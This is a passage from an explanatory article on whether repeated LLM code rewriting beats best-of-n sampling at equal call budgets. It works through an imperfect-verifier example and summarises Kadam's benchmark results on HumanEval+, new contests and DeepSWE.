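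Functional tests miss much of this damage. A rewrite can pass every test while adding a security hole or unnecessary classes. If "better" means only "correct", the break-even formula treats such a rewrite as neutral. A designer who also cares about security or simplicity has to count the damage in r, which moves the stopping point earlier.

### Why more candidates can lead to worse choices

Every round adds programs, which gives an imperfect judge more chances to pick a wrong one. Suppose half of a model's programs are correct, 49% are wrong in ways the judge always detects, and 1% are wrong but the judge ranks them above any correct program. The judge ranks the pool and returns the top program.

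| Programs in the pool | Pool contains a correct program | Judge returns a correct program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 94% | 90% |
| 8 | 99.6% | 92% |
| 16 | over 99.9% | 85% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 37% |

Up to about eight programs, the growing chance of having a correct one outweighs the growing chance of having a deceptive one. Beyond that, the judge's accuracy falls, although the oracle score keeps rising. *Inference Scaling fLaws* (2024) is an early paper on these limits of resampling with an imperfect verifier.

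Repeated rounds have the same problem, and they draw more programs than the pool size suggests. OpenDeepThink keeps 20 programs at a time but writes 65 in all. At the rates in the example, 65 independent draws would include a deceptive program about 48% of the time. Once one appears, the tournament keeps it as a leader and makes rewritten copies of it.

In the invented pool at the start, only about 40% of the programs that passed the judge's pass/fail check were correct. Drawing more programs from the same model until one passes makes a pass more likely, but it doesn't make a program that passes more likely to be correct.

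### Sampling and rewriting at equal cost

A fair test of further rounds compares them with a method that uses the same number of calls only to sample and choose. Kadam ran such comparisons on a large scale in *Beyond Passing Tests*, released in October 2026. The main experiment covered ten techniques for improving code, plus single answers, with Claude Opus 5.5, gpt-oss-120b and two Gemma 4 models. Each technique had budgets of 1, 4, 8 and 16 calls per task, counting every call to a critic or reviewer, and Kadam ran each configuration three times.

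The reference method, best-of-n, writes n programs and discards those that fail the public examples in the prompt. It then ranks the rest with static analysers, ordinary software that looks for style faults and security risks without running the code. Three of its rivals revise a program repeatedly:

- Self-Refine, in which the model criticises its own program and rewrites it
- a reviewer, which does the criticising in a separate conversation
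- an analyser loop, which feeds the analysers' findings back to the model and keeps a revision only if it passes the public examples and has fewer findings.

Best-of-n selects on the analysers' findings, so Kadam gave most weight to four measures that it doesn't select on: code complexity, a model judge's readability rating, and two security benchmarks that also require the program to work. Across four models, these measures gave 16 comparisons with each of the other methods. At four calls, best-of-n was clearly better than Self-Refine in eight comparisons and clearly worse in one, with no clear difference in seven. It was clearly better than the reviewer in four and clearly worse in three, with no clear difference in nine. It was clearly better than the analyser loop in five and clearly worse in one, with no clear difference in ten.

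With the same number of calls, best-of-n left 4.2 to 5.4 fewer maintainability issues per thousand lines of code than Self-Refine. Self-Refine did remove 0.9 to 4.1 issues per thousand lines compared with a single answer, depending on the model, but that gain came from using more calls. Without the sampling baseline, it would have been wrongly attributed to rewriting. At the larger budgets of 8 and 16 calls, the analyser loop was the only one of the three that beat best-of-n on this measure. That loop works directly on the analysers' findings, and the model judge rated its code lower than best-of-n's on all four models.

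The correctness results depend on the test. The table gives the share of tasks solved with four calls. The models may have seen the HumanEval+ tasks in training, while the new contests were held after every model's training ended.

| Test and model | Single answer | Best of 4 | Self-Refine | Reviewer | Analyser loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+, Opus 5.5 | 96.4% | 98.1% | 89.5% | 95.8% | 90.2% |
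| HumanEval+, Gemma 4 31B | 96.1% | 94.0% | 85.0% | 92.3% | 86.1% |
| HumanEval+, gpt-oss-120b | 81.3% | 84.9% | 81.6% | 89.4% | 84.9% |
| New contests, Opus 5.5 | 69.8% | 68.0% | 67.9% | 65.9% | 72.2% |
| New contests, Gemma 4 31B | 27.7% | 29.1% | 26.2% | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| New contests, gpt-oss-120b | 21.9% | 25.3% | 24.1% | 22.9% | 22.7% |

On HumanEval+, the two models that started at 96% lost 7 and 11 points with Self-Refine, while the weakest model lost nothing. The break-even formula predicts a loss when so few programs are left to repair. For Opus 5.5 to lose 7 points, the revisions must have broken at least about 7% of its correct programs, more than twice the damage rate in OpenDeepThink. Kadam also considers contamination, in which a model has memorised solutions during training and a revision moves away from them. The data can't separate the two explanations.

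On the new contests, no difference from a single answer or from best-of-n exceeded the margin of error of about 6 points, so OpenDeepThink's repair rates may not apply to other systems. If rewriting had repaired 24.2% of wrong programs and broken 3.1% of correct ones, as it did in OpenDeepThink, one rewrite of every program should have raised gpt-oss-120b from 22% to about 40%, but Self-Refine raised it only to 24%. Self-Refine had the model criticize each program without a rival to compare it with, but OpenDeepThink repaired 15.7% of wrong programs even when it rewrote them without any feedback. Differences in the models and in the difficulty of the problems probably explain much of the gap.

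The case for stopping early with Opus 5.5 was stronger on repository tasks. On DeepSWE, a set of 113 long software tasks from 2026, it solved 75.2% with a single run. Self-Refine lowered that to 68.5% and the analyser loop to 66.2%, and both drops were just beyond the margin of error. Choosing the best of four runs gave 71.9% and using the reviewer gave 76.6%, neither clearly different from the single run.

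On both Gemma models, best-of-n's HumanEval+ score fell as it drew more samples. On the larger model, a security score also fell beyond four samples. Kadam attributes the loss of correctness to an imperfect verifier. The public examples let some wrong programs through, and the analysers rank the remaining programs by tidiness, so a larger pool contains more tidy programs that fail the hidden tests.

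Kadam then compared 66 published techniques on Gemma 4 31B. By point estimate, 51 of them improved on a single answer in the quality they targeted. Only one beat best-of-n by more than the margin of error, when about two would be expected to do so by chance. Another 22 were clearly worse than best-of-n.

None of the ten techniques in the main experiment is a judge tournament with pairwise comparisons and a surviving population, so the study doesn't refute OpenDeepThink's gains on hard problems. The study also gave the techniques equal budgets of calls, not tokens, and the three revising methods usually stopped after using about 60% of their calls. They might have done better if they had used the rest, though the declines on HumanEval+ and DeepSWE suggest that some stopped too late.
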